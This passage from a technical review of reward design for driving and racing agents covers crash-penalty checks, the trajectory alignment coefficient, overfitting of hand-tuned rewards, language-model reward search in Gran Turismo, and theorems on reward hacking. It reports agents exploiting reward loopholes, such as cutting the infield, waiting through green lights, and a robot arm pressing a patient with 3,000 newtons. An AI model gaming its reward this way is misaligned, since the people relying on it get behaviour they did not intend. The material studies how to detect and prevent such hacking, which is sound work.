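All nine rewards scored driving above staying parked, even for a car that crashed more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Under seven of them, a car that crashed on every trip still scored better than a parked one. Under the strictest, driving still scored better at 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate. Knox and colleagues estimated that rate roughly, by taking police-reported collisions for the age group and assuming that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, but even a large error would not close a 2,000-fold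 gap. One of the nine rewards came from Jaritz and colleagues' work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The last reward in the table for the imaginary track, which passed the preference check, encourages a great deal of risk-taking. A legal lap returns −50, idling −100 and hitting the barrier −105, so attempting a lap beats idling whenever the chance of success is above about 9 per cent. An agent that hit the barrier on nine attempts in ten would average −99.5, which is still slightly better than idling. This is acceptable and even useful in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and the agent needs practice, but it would be dangerous with a real car.

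Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to its passenger, one death would cancel out the value of 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. A complete reward would also have to put a dollar value on injuries, damage and delay.

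### The objection that heavy penalties stop the car

Many designers keep crash penalties low so that an unskilled agent does not learn to stay parked. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for the very small penalty in its reward for city driving. An agent earns up to 100 points for route completion, and a collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point. An agent that crashes halfway therefore scores 49, compared with 0 for staying parked.

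If such leniency is only temporary shaping, as Knox and colleagues propose, the designer has a true reward, which determines when a policy is good enough to use, and a training reward, which may be more lenient for a time. The risk check applies to the true reward. If a paper uses one reward for both purposes, the reviewer should hold it to the stricter standard.

### Outcomes the reward ignores or counts twice

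If an outcome has no effect on the reward, the agent has no incentive to seek or avoid it. Knox and colleagues list outcomes that matter in driving, including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A reviewer can check whether the reward accounts for one of these by comparing the returns of two trajectories that differ only in that outcome. On the imaginary track, the legal lap that flattened the marker cones has the same return of −50 as one that leaves them standing, so damage is missing from the reward.

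The same test finds redundant attributes. If changing one outcome changes several terms, the reward may count that outcome more heavily than the designer intended. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs. Both penalties include damage to the car, though the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other objects and damage to the car, and dropping the car damage because the repair costs already include it.

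*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains a driving agent in the CARLA simulator with a reward that has this kind of overlap. The agent loses points for its sideways distance from the route, for being in the wrong lane and for each new lane invasion. A car that drifts across a lane marking can incur all three penalties for one mistake. The overlap may be deliberate, but a reviewer should add up the three penalties before judging whether each weight is reasonable.

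### Scoring a whole ranking

The preference check finds individual errors but doesn't say which of two imperfect rewards is closer to what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and a program ranks the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient is

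σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only in the returns, and Y₀ those that are tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

In their example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which returns 4 on average. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

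The four rewards in the table for the imaginary track have coefficients of −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. The coefficient rises with each correction, so it is useful while a designer is adjusting the penalties.

However, the score treats every error alike. Suppose the designer keeps the barrier penalty of 100 but drops the off-course penalty. The reward then ranks only one pair wrongly, the legal lap and the cut, so its score is 0.6, the same as for the reward with a barrier penalty of 50. But the best policy is to cut the infield under the first reward and to drive a legal lap under the second. The designer needs to check which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

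Ties lower the coefficient less than reversals do. With undiscounted one-lap episodes, a reward for centreline progress alone gives both the skilled and the novice legal lap 1,000 points and a parked car 0. If a designer ranks the skilled lap first and the parked car last, the reward agrees with the designer on two of the three pairs and ties the third, so the coefficient is 2/√6, or 0.82. If the reward had ranked the novice lap above the skilled one, the coefficient would have been 0.33.

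Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient. The shaping result requires the trajectories in each pair to have the same distribution of starting states. On the imaginary track, the potential adds 50 points to a lap from the starting line but only 25 to a run that begins halfway round, so shaping could reverse their order.

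### Tests with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. In the task, an agent on a small grid must find food and water and spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Each participant worked under all three conditions. The researchers trained agents on both rewards to find out which was better.

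| Help given | Better reward chosen | Reported workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants chose no better than chance. Most participants preferred having the plot, and one explained that it showed which trajectories were out of order. Participants also chose faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include producing the ranking. The "expert" ranking came from the measure that the researchers later used to judge the agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but a mistaken ranking could mislead the designer.

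*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander from scratch. Agents trained on rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on rewards from the other five. Results varied widely within each group. People who saw the coefficient adjusted the weights only slightly less often, an average of 44 times compared with 50.

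The number of rankings needed depends on the task. In the food-and-water grid, scores from 12 trajectories, which make 66 pairs when fully ranked, correlated closely with scores from 1,200. Ma and colleagues found that in Gran Turismo the coefficient did not predict which trained agents people would prefer until the researchers had collected enough preferences. They collected 400 for that test, but their design experiments had gathered only 10 per round for at most four rounds, so they doubt that the coefficient helped much there. The choice of trajectories also matters. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards, to get a variety of behaviour.

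### Checking trained agents

Some faults in a reward function appear only when an agent exploits them. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with an older driving reward called Roach, which rewards a car for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps collecting reward. Lights in the simulator stay red for long periods and green for short ones, and some agents learned to wait through the green. Many later stopped doing this, but even the final policy slowed down as it approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red.

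To test for such a loophole, Knox and colleagues recommend taking a recorded trajectory and changing only the bad behaviour. If the car waited after the light changed, the reviewer would compare the return of that trajectory with the return of one in which the car moves off when the light changes. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages waiting.

The reviewer also needs measures that the agent was not trained to maximize. On the imaginary track, these should include:

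- the share of laps with a cut;
- the seconds off the track per lap, including the worst laps as well as the average;
- the lap time, averaged over legal laps only;
- the shares of attempts that end at the barrier or run out of time.

On its own, the average time off the track can hide a cut on one lap in fifteen, as it did under the constraint. If an agent drives 100 laps without a cut, its true rate of cutting could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the reviewer needs about 300 laps without a cut. The reviewer also needs to test agents from several training runs, since one clean agent is weak evidence of what the next run will produce.

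Measures outside the reward also have faults. California requires companies to report how far their autonomous cars travel per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a driver who takes over readily makes this figure worse while preventing collisions, so it should be read together with the distance per collision. CARLA counts a collision as the agent's fault even when another car runs a red light and hits the agent's car from behind.

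Combining several measures into one score can also hide differences. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, a rule-based driver scored higher overall than their agent (73 against 64), but it drove more slowly (an average of 12.5 km/h against 16.4) and committed 4.5 times as many offences for driving too slowly.

Agents with similar scores can have learned different things. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared driving agents trained on three rewards. The agents' accuracy ranged only from 96.7 to 97.4 per cent. The agent with a reward for following its route gave 33.5 per cent of its network's attention to the route markers. An agent whose reward also penalized getting too close to other cars gave the markers 16.4 per cent, and gave more attention to other vehicles than the first agent did. This difference doesn't prove that either agent drives better,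 but it is a reason for the reviewer to test them in situations where the route and the traffic conflict.

### Whether driving rewards have improved

Later surveys found many of the same faults. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) report that most of the papers they reviewed added up terms for safety, progress and other aims. Nine left out comfort. The reviewers repeat the warning that a car facing an obstacle may earn more reward by crashing than by waiting, since the penalty for lost time keeps growing. They found no general method for validating rewards apart from the checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider hard to apply by hand in realistic traffic. They suggest generating dangerous scenarios automatically as a first step. Delavari and colleagues, surveying work in CARLA, list speed control and distance from the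 lane centre among the most common reward terms, so rewards that include hints about how to drive remain popular.

Rewards published in 2026 are somewhat better specified than earlier ones but handle risk little better. *Dreaming Across Towns* specifies in detail when an episode ends, including after 1 second of continuous off-road driving or 3 seconds in the wrong lane. However, its reward gives 50 points per unit of progress and deducts 500 for a collision, so ten units of progress offset the collision penalty.

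Benabdelouahad and colleagues tested one reward that gives 0.2 points for each step of progress and deducts 1 for a collision. A drive lasts up to 80 steps, so a crash halfway scores 40 × 0.2 − 1 = 7 points, while a parked car scores 0. Their most complete reward adds 0.2 points for each comfortable step. If a parked car counts as comfortable, it scores 16 and the crash scores at most 15, so this reward narrowly passes the preference check. A complete drive scores 32 before penalties for getting too close to other cars. Even with those penalties, an agent that completed one trip in six and crashed on the others would score more on average than a parked one.

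Other projects train one agent on many versions of a reward. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), an agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses α + 0.1v for a collision, where v is its speed and α is drawn at random between 0 and 3 during training. With no reward for partial progress, a crash always scores below staying parked, ignoring some much smaller terms. But if each drive has one goal and every failure is a crash at 10 m/s, driving scores higher on average than staying parked once the agent succeeds more than 50 per cent of the time with α = 0, or 80 per cent with α = 3. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) also draws its collision weight at random, between 0 and 1, and gives it to the agent as an input. A reviewer of such a system has to check the weight the agent will receive in use, since a weight near zero means almost no penalty for crashing.

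The best evidence that simpler rewards can work comes from Jaeger and colleagues. They reward only the share of the route completed, reduce that reward for minor offences such as speeding, and end the episode for major ones. Because the agent can collect only 100 points, it earns nothing by waiting at a light. Their agent scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, against 22 for Roach with its original training settings, and its rate of collisions with other vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42. It also trained on 30 times as much data as earlier work, so the reward does not account for the whole difference. With equal amounts of data, which reward did better depended on how much experience went into each update of the network. Roach's reward scored 34 with small batches, against 21 for the new one. With batches four times as large, the new reward reached 38 and Roach's fell to 2 because its agents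 got stuck and did not drive on many routes.

This reward fails the preference check, yet the trained agent crashed less than the agents it replaced. An agent that can usually complete the route is strongly deterred from crashing, because it would lose all the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. The deterrent is weaker when the only safe choice is to stop. Suppose the agent is halfway along its route and a stationary vehicle blocks the road. Stopping there earns 50 points, crashing earns 49 and completing the route earns 100. Before discounting, trying to squeeze past has a higher expected return than stopping whenever the chance of success is above about 2 per cent.

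## Revising the reward by hand or with language models

Most designers create reward functions by trial and error. They write a first version, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust a weight or add a term, and repeat until the agent behaves well. All eight author teams who told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards had worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, of whom 92 per cent had used trial and error for their latest reward.

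The method does catch obvious faults. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because the designers had already noticed and removed them. However, an agent's behavior also depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training. Designers may therefore fit the reward to the algorithm and training length used in their trials, then use it with another algorithm or train for much longer.

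Suppose the designer of the imaginary track stops each trial after a few hours, when the agent still needs 70 seconds for a legal lap. Cutting saves it 24 seconds and takes it off the track for 1.5 seconds, so it keeps cutting until the penalty exceeds 24/1.5 = 16 points per second off the track. The designer settles on 20 and trains the final agent for a week. By the time this agent can lap legally in 50 seconds, a penalty of 3 would be enough to stop it from cutting. At 20, a slip of 0.2 seconds loses 4 points, as much as 4 seconds of lap time, so the agent will slow down in the corners to avoid slips.

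### How much a good reward depends on the learner

Booth and colleagues measured this effect on the food-and-water grid that Muslimani and colleagues later used. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the true objective is the number of steps in each 200-step episode on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this grid is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

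The researchers trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did over all of training. They then changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. In a smaller experiment, they compared four learning algorithms on 107 functions. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

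| What changed | Reward functions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Knowing which rewards worked best in one setting was therefore almost no help in predicting which would work best in another. One reward function gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent an estimated 87,000 to 102,000 training steps not hungry at γ = 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

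The results for the discount factor are hard to interpret, because changing γ can also change which policy is best, as it did in Jueng's grid. Some of those rewards may have made the wrong policy best, rather than becoming hard to learn from. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm doesn't affect which policy is best, but those rankings barely agreed either. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each score averaged only ten runs.

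Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid. They tried about four rewards each on average. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of the rewards were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but fewer than half were also correct when they were in opposite corners.

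Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy positions. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice when the researchers tested both with standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

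Participants wrote incorrect rewards mainly because they judged each state on its own. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number seems reasonable, but because rewards add up over an episode, the best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking. Similarly, a car that earns points for every second on the racing line can accumulate them by parking there. In the study, 83 per cent of participants judged states in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

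### Which revisions are legitimate

Knox and colleagues object to trial and error partly because the reward function defines the problem, and a designer should not change a problem to suit one attempt at solving it. They accept two kinds of revision. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the training method. A designer may also change the true reward after learning something from an agent about what the task should measure, provided the change reflects only what was learned.

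On the imaginary track, a designer who sees the agent cut across the infield can legitimately add a penalty of 3 points per second on the infield, because the time-only reward left out the track limits. Lowering the penalty to 1 because early agents drive timidly would not be legitimate, since the cut would then return −47.5 and again beat the legal lap's −50. The designer can instead treat timid driving as a training problem, for example by starting from a better policy, and keep the penalty of 3 in the true reward.

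Booth and colleagues similarly advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Separating the two also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm, a rival algorithm tested on that reward starts at a disadvantage.

Designers can avoid fitting the reward to an algorithm by adjusting it against ranked recordings instead of newly trained agents. The practitioners who tuned the lunar lander's reward by hand did this, but it still took them more than 40 adjustments on average. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* therefore also automates the step. For each pair of recorded trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂, it calculates

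y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if a person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh squeezes the difference between −1 and 1, and α sets how sharply. A program then adjusts the reward to make the average over all pairs as high as possible, which puts as many pairs as it can in the right order. In Gran Turismo 7, rewards fitted in this way produced more distinct driving styles than rewards fitted with the usual method. The result still depends on the recordings, and if none of them contains a cut, the fitted reward may favour cutting.

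### Giving the loop to a language model

Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems published in 2024, use language models to write and revise rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes both and compares Eureka with later methods. Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and the model generates a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. It then gives the model a record of how each term of that reward changed during training, and the model generates improved versions. In one round on a button-pressing robot task, policies trained on the eight rewards had success rates between 0 and 89 per cent. Text2Reward also generates reward code from a description of the task. In its interactive version, a person watches videos of the agent and types corrections.

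The aim of such a search is to find

R* = the reward R that maximizes E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that training produces with reward R, F is the score the designer gives that policy, and E is the average over training runs. The formula includes the training procedure A, so the search looks for the reward that works best with one algorithm and one length of training. This is the same overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in manual design.

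F stands in for the true reward, so a mistake in F misdirects the whole search. On the imaginary track, F has to count only legal laps, whether it measures lap time or the share of laps finished. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to revise both the reward and the training scenarios for a simulated car. The paper defines F as the task success rate, which a traffic offence does not affect unless it stops the car from completing its task.

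### Searching for a reward in Gran Turismo

Ma and colleagues wanted a search that needs no formula for F, because good racing conduct is hard to put into one. Their system starts from a one-line instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". It then repeats five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads the instruction and a list of the variables that describe the car, the track and the opponents. It writes ten candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of several terms. The system runs the code on random situations and sends back any errors for correction.
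2. **Filter.** The system scores each candidate with the trajectory alignment coefficient, using comparisons of agents from earlier rounds, and keeps the best five.
3. **Train.** It trains one agent on each of the five rewards, for a fifth of the final training length. After the first round, the new agents also learn from the stored experience of the previous round's best agent.
4. **Compare.** A vision-language model examines the agents in pairs. For each pair, it receives driving data and up to three minutes of video in 15-second clips, and describes what both cars do. A language model reads the descriptions and picks the better agent. The system combines the ten results into a ranking.
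5. **Take feedback.** A person watches the best agent and writes comments. The next prompt contains these comments, the reward's code and a record of how each term changed during training.

After four rounds, the system trains new agents on the final reward for the full training length. Before that, each search trains 20 agents, which together take about four times as much training as one finished Gran Turismo Sophy agent.

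Ma and colleagues tested the final agents in four-lap races on Lago Maggiore, starting last behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Some agents took illegal shortcuts, so the researchers measured time off course as well as time in contact with other cars. They trained five Gran Turismo Sophy agents and set the limit for each measure at the highest value among them. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

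They ran three versions of the search ten times each. The version labelled Text2Reward generated one reward per round and used human feedback, but had no filter or comparison. Another version replaced the human feedback with a language model's summary of the agent's behavior.

| | Full system | Text2Reward | No human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
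| Agents that beat Gran Turismo Sophy's average placing | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

Gran Turismo Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leading car, while a human player who regularly ranks in the top 5 per cent averaged 549 metres. The search can therefore find a reward at least as good as one that experts refined over years, but did so in only three of ten attempts. The limits were no stricter than the worst result among five existing agents, so an agent could pass and still sometimes leave the track.

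### What the human feedback added

The difference between 10 and 8 valid agents could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 10 and 3 is unlikely to be. Without human feedback, the search still produced fast agents, but most broke the limits.

However, the comparison probably understates what a language model could contribute. The researchers told the model to describe the agent's behavior without judging whether it was good or bad, while the person, who was one of the researchers, could say directly what was wrong. A model instructed to look for rule-breaking might have done better.

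All 200 rewards that Ma and colleagues analysed from the full system included a penalty for leaving the track. The rewards differed largely in their weights, which the language model chose while writing the code. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make nearly every reward closely match their best one on recorded driving. On the imaginary track, too, the size of a single penalty determines whether the cut or the legal lap scores higher.

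A close match on recordings was not always enough. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of two poor rewards and retrained agents on them. One reward then worked well, but the other led to better race results and more collisions.

To test the judging model, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents. Two people agreed with each other on 79 per cent of pairs. The model agreed with people on 74 per cent when it had both video and driving data, 71 per cent with driving data alone, and 63 per cent with video alone. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The people had only the video, so the model evidently used the driving data to make up for interpreting video less well than they did.

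The filter contributed little because its predictions became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, and none of these searches collected that many. Any advantage of the full system over Text2Reward therefore probably came from choosing among five trained agents.

These results come from one car on one track. GPT-4o wrote the rewards and GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, and both models are now well behind the best. The track was Lago Maggiore, where the original Gran Turismo Sophy had become slower without its off-course penalty, so it seemed to gain little from leaving the track. If a search can produce agents that profit from shortcuts even there, the Circuit de la Sarthe would be a harder test.

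### Newer models and the same gap

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* repeated this kind of search with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, writing every reward. It compared six published methods on simulated robot tasks, but not the one by Ma and colleagues. The methods performed similarly, and only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped. Over five rounds, the policies improved, but the rewards did not generally move closer to the benchmarks' own. This fits the formula for R*, since a search can improve the policy without finding a better description of the task.

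Two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. They gave 75 clips high marks for completion, but gave 11 of those very low marks for naturalness. In one task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

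A vision-language model that judges the agents may not catch such behavior. Claude Opus 5 matched the human raters on low-scoring policies, but on high-scoring ones its ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The benchmark scores also have faults, so these differences don't measure only the judge's errors. But errors among the best policies do the most harm, because a search selects the policies with the highest ratings.

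Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, tried to improve the feedback. They give the example of a four-legged robot that is told to trot but earns a high reward for speed by dragging itself forward on its front legs. Their system records every reward it has tried, along with a video model's description of the resulting behavior, and can return to an earlier version when a revision makes things worse. People preferred its results to those of earlier methods in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, a modest advantage. The measures sometimes gave conflicting results. When a simulated robot had to crawl sideways like a crab, Text2Reward did better than their system on measured foot contacts (65 per cent against 48), but a video model rated the movement it produced far lower (2.7 out of 5 against 4.4).

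*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving agent with a reward based partly on vision-language models' judgements of how dangerous a scene looks. The agent had the highest success rate of those tested, and its collision severity was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest rival that also used a vision-language model. Most of that difference would not have been visible if the paper had reported only success rates.

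Some faults are not visible on video to either a person or a model. In the robot study, the judging model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves. Contact force is not visible on video from any angle. A racing game can measure exactly how long each tyre was off the track, so a designer can use that figure to disqualify agents and have the judge assess only the parts of their driving that are harder to measure.

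## Shortcuts nobody listed, and how far a reward can rule them out

Every check and penalty so far needs someone to think of the shortcut first. A trained agent may still find one that nobody imagined.

Theorists have asked whether a written reward can be safe against all shortcuts at once. Under a strict definition of safety, a useful reward is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. Other researchers have tried to make agents cautious wherever the reward might be wrong. Their methods work in small test environments, but each has faults that a racing designer would encounter.

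### When a written reward can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, the written one and the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_written(π) < J_written(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a change that raises the written return can never lower the true one. The definition covers any two policies, not only the best ones, because training passes through many policies and may never reach the best.

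Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. In this example, the reward can safely omit rooms only if their combined value to the owner is no greater than that of any single room it includes.

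A reward that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the written reward gives 1 point per room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, the written and true rewards are an unhackable pair. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the robot still earns more for cleaning those two.

These results hold only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, and the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 points under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing under the written reward and 1 point under the true one, so the two rewards rank these plans in opposite orders.

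The same thing happens on the imaginary track. Suppose the written reward deducts a flat 50 points for a lap with a cut, on top of the penalty for time, but the designer considers such a lap as bad as a 150-second lap. The agent can take the bend in three ways, or choose among them at random.

| Conduct | Written return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Quick legal lap (50 s) | −50 | −50 |
| Slow legal lap (90 s) | −90 | −90 |
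| Lap with the cut (46 s) | −96 | −150 |
| Quick legal lap half the time, cut half the time | −73 | −100 |

The written and true rewards rank the three pure laps in the same order. But an agent that cuts on every other lap gets a higher written return and a lower true return than one that always drives slowly and legally.

Mixtures of quick legal laps and cuts show why this is hard to avoid. For a mixture to be exactly as good as the slow legal lap, it needs 13 per cent quick laps under the written reward and 60 per cent under the true reward. Any mixture in between scores higher than the slow lap under the written reward but lower under the true one. This gap closes only when the two percentages are equal, which requires a penalty of exactly 104 points.

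Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. When all stochastic policies are allowed, a written reward is impossible to hack only if it is trivial (every policy gets the same return) or equivalent to the true reward (both rank all policies identically).

Considering only policies that are already good doesn't help. Suppose one agent drives quick legal laps but is slow on 2 in 100, while another cuts on 1 in 100. The slow laps lower the first agent's average return by 0.8 points under both rewards. The cuts lower the second agent's by 0.46 points under the written reward and 1 point under the true one. Both agents are within about a point of the best possible return, but the written reward ranks the second agent higher and the true reward ranks the first higher. Restricting the agent to nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either.

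An unhackable reward is easier to find when the set of policies is finite. If the agent on the imaginary track can drive only the three pure laps, any penalty of 44 points or more is unhackable. At exactly 44, the written reward scores the slow legal lap and the cut equally, but this tie doesn't reverse the ranking of any two laps. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, some reward is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true one. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment qualifies. But most training methods explore with random actions, so the agent passes through policies outside that set.

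### What the theorem leaves open

A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. With the 50-point penalty, the quick legal lap still has the highest return under the written reward, so an agent that learns well will drive it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible policy at every stage of training, which few designers would have expected.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts harmless disagreements in which a policy has a low written return but a high true one. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward gives no credit for doing so. They suggest that later work ignore small differences in true return and weigh each disagreement by how likely it is to arise during training.

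They conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. A wall around the infield limits the set of policies by removing every policy that cuts across, however rarely. A quantilizer limits optimisation by choosing at random from, say, the top 10 per cent of policies instead of taking the best. If one policy in a thousand exploits a loophole, and all of these score in the top 10 per cent, the quantilizer picks one of them 1 per cent of the time. An agent that always takes the top-scoring policy might pick one every time. The drawback is that the quantilizer usually drives a slower lap than it could.

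*Reward Function Design*, a forum post about future AI systems, discusses another way to limit optimisation. Training gradually fits an agent's motivations to its reward, including the reward's errors, so a developer might stop this process before the fit becomes too close. The post argues that stopping it at a set time is too crude, and that stopping it selectively creates difficult problems.

### Tasks that no reward on single steps can describe

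A designer who knows exactly which policies are acceptable may still be unable to write a reward for them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets of policies, no Markov reward makes the policies in the set score higher than all others. Markov rewards, the standard kind, depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Adding two posts to the middle of the imaginary track shows why. The designer accepts passing both on the left or both on the right, but not one on each side. The road narrows between the posts, so the car reaches the second post in the same state whichever side it took at the first. The reward for passing the first post is a on the left and b on the right, and the reward for passing the second is c on the left and d on the right.

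| Lap | Total reward from the posts | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | a + c | Yes |
| Right, right | b + d | Yes |
| Left, right | a + d | No |
| Right, left | b + c | No |

The two acceptable laps together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers the designer chooses, the acceptable laps can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If each acceptable lap earns 10, the unacceptable ones average 10, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

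In a blog post of the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that. A racing agent wouldn't have this particular problem, because its state normally includes the car's velocity.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the complete set of best policies under some Markov reward exactly when it contains every policy that chooses only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state, and no others. Any mixture of two best policies is therefore also a best policy, and a designer can't make one particular random policy the only best one. For example, a racing agent might need to overtake on each side half the time so that opponents can't predict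 it. A Markov reward can make both sides equally good, but then always overtaking on the left is as good as alternating at random.

Such limits are common in small environments. Skalse and colleagues examined one with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. There are 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, and rewards can produce only 12 of them. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were ones that no reward could single out. These sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

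Some of the impossible cases are harmless. For example, a designer may want a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish a policy that would take that action from one that wouldn't, but the two policies behave identically. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, which makes these two equally good.

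A reward can rule out forbidden policies in more cases if the acceptable ones don't all have to score the same. Suppose the only forbidden lap is the one that passes both posts on the left. No reward makes the other three laps equally good and this one worse. But if each pass on the left loses 1 point, the forbidden lap loses 2 points and the others lose 1 or 0, so the forbidden lap ranks last.

### Adding memory or more than one score

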